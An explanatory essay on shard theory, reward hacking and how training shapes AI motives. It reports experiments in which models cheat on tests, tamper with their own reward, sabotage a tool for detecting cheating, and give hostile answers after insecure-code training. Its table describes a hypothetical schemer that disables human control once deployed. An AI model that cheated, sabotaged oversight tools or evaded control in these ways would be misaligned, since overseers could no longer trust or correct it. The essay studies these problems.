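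Turner still denies that *reward hacking*, which is common in language models, shows that they want reward. A model that writes the expected answers into a program, instead of solving the problem, has found an unintended way to pass the tests. To count as a reward optimiser by his definition, it would have to reliably choose getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward. A model's written reasoning doesn't settle this either. "To get a higher reward, I should do X" might express a real aim, but it might also be a loose way of talking about doing well, an imitation of AI characters in books, or a sign that the model is seeking reward as a means to something else.

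In the most direct test, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic in 2024 trained models on a series of increasingly serious ways to cheat, ending with a chance to rewrite their own reward. The models did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Turner reasonably counts this in his favour, but a model might leave its reward alone because of its earlier safety training or because it didn't notice the opportunity. He has since committed himself to a clearer test, predicting that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a system that both chooses reward over the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, and tries to influence the reward signal itself.

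Other experiments suggest that the reasoning behind a rewarded action affects what a model learns from it. Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Turner (2025) instructed a model to cheat on coding tests and discarded every answer in which it did. They then trained it on only the honest answers, without the instruction. The model still cheated more often than before, probably because the honest answers contained reasoning about how to satisfy the tests.

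Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a larger effect. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheats worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to the tasks. When they asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they repeated the training with instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model cheated just as readily, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

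The same behaviour earned the same reward in both versions, so a theory based only on reward would predict the same values. The difference must come from something else that was going on in the model. This fits Turner and Pope's central idea, but it also fits a rival account. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that language models learn to simulate many characters when they learn to predict text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a model that cheats against instructions learns that it is the sort of character who cheats, and such characters do other bad things, but a model that cheats with permission does not learn this about itself.

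The persona account better explains a result that Jan Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without telling them it was insecure. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code to teach a class. It seems more likely that the opinion about enslaving humans was already available as part of a character than that strengthening the habits behind insecure code built it from nothing. If so, much of what a language model values forms while it learns from text, before it receives any reward.

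### What selection leaves undecided

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris approach the same problem through selection. Their *behavioral selection model* considers *cognitive patterns*, meaning anything in an AI's thinking that influences what it does, and asks which patterns would cause themselves to survive training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes three kinds that would all do well. Applied to a delivery robot that earns reward by avoiding lawns, they look like this:

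| Pattern | Why the robot avoids lawns in training | What it might do once in use |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | It wants reward, or to remain in use | Trip the sensor if it can |
| Schemer | It wants power later for some other goal, and has to get through training first | Disable whatever lets people control it |
| Kludge | It has a collection of aims that happened to earn reward, such as undamaged grass | Keep avoiding lawns, and perhaps fences |

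If all three earn the maximum reward, selection doesn't favour any one of them. Shard theory in effect predicts the kludge, because reinforcement builds up aims piece by piece and the first ones to form keep earning reward. Chan's argument about varied tasks supports the fitness-seeker instead. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns that the model leaves out an AI's reflection on its own motivations, which might turn out to be the main influence on them. Ruthenis and Ngo describe this stage of reflection.

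Current tests don't distinguish the three well. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* argues that most methods for studying a model's persona describe its behaviour in ordinary situations without looking for evidence that would separate competing explanations. Training might then improve a model's scores on safety tests without changing its underlying motives. The experiments on cheating with and without permission are a partial exception, because the researchers held the rewarded behaviour fixed and looked for differences elsewhere.

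### Genes, culture and the missing definition

Turner and Pope argued that the genome can't specify most values directly, because it would have to locate concepts such as death in a brain that hasn't learned them yet, and where the brain stores a concept differs from person to person. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected in 2022 that many human values are heritable. Twin studies find, for example, that genes account for part of the variation in people's political attitudes.

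Turner replies that a trait can be heritable without being built in. Mathematical ability, for example, is heritable even though the genome doesn't contain algebra. Genes can make some values more likely by affecting how fast parts of the brain learn, how they are connected, or how strongly they respond to particular rewards. This is a good answer to the objection that heritability refutes the theory. But it weakens the claim that reinforcement schedules explain people's values, because two children with the same experiences could learn different things from them.

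Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain in order to make AI safe, gives the innate part a larger role. He divides the brain into a large system that learns from scratch and a smaller one that steers it. He thinks the disgust reaction, for example, is innate, but that people learn the concept of disgust and most of the reaction's triggers. *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, reports great progress the year before on how innate drives such as compassion and norm-following might work, but much slower progress in applying this to AI. His main concern is a future brain-like learning algorithm, which he expects to be more powerful than language models. If he is right that compassion depends on special innate drives, an AI trained with a simple reward for helpful behaviour may not acquire it, however carefully developers schedule the training.

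Another objection is that much human learning is top-down. People adopt values because a parent explained them, a religion taught them or an argument persuaded them. Someone can become a vegetarian after reading a book and then find that meat no longer appeals to her. Her beliefs changed what she found rewarding, whereas reward changed the robot's behaviour. A defender can say that earlier reinforcement made her responsive to arguments and to other people's approval, and that shards that plan ahead can choose what will reinforce them. Both points are plausible, but they make the theory much less specific. To predict her change of mind, we would need to know the book and how she reasons, as well as her history of rewards. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* predicts that culture will shape the motives of AI systems too, once they can remember more and communicate better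 with each other.

Nobody has defined a shard mathematically, which supporters and critics agree is a weakness. In the lawn example, the shard is easy to find because it consists of the weights for grass. In a large network, the same weights contribute to thousands of behaviours, and no procedure can list the network's shards from a description of it. The theory also doesn't specify how bids combine into a decision. Turner says he put the theory aside partly because he hadn't yet confirmed some of his basic suspicions about real systems by experiment. The maze study shows that researchers can make progress without a definition, but only by choosing in advance a goal to look for, such as cheese.

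Levine notes that we still need a theory that predicts an agent's utility function from its training. The policy-gradient formula gives the exact effect of each reward on each weight, so in a sense designers can already make this prediction by running the training and looking at the result. But they lack a shorter method for working out from the training data, before training, whether the robot will end up avoiding grass, red fences or complaints.
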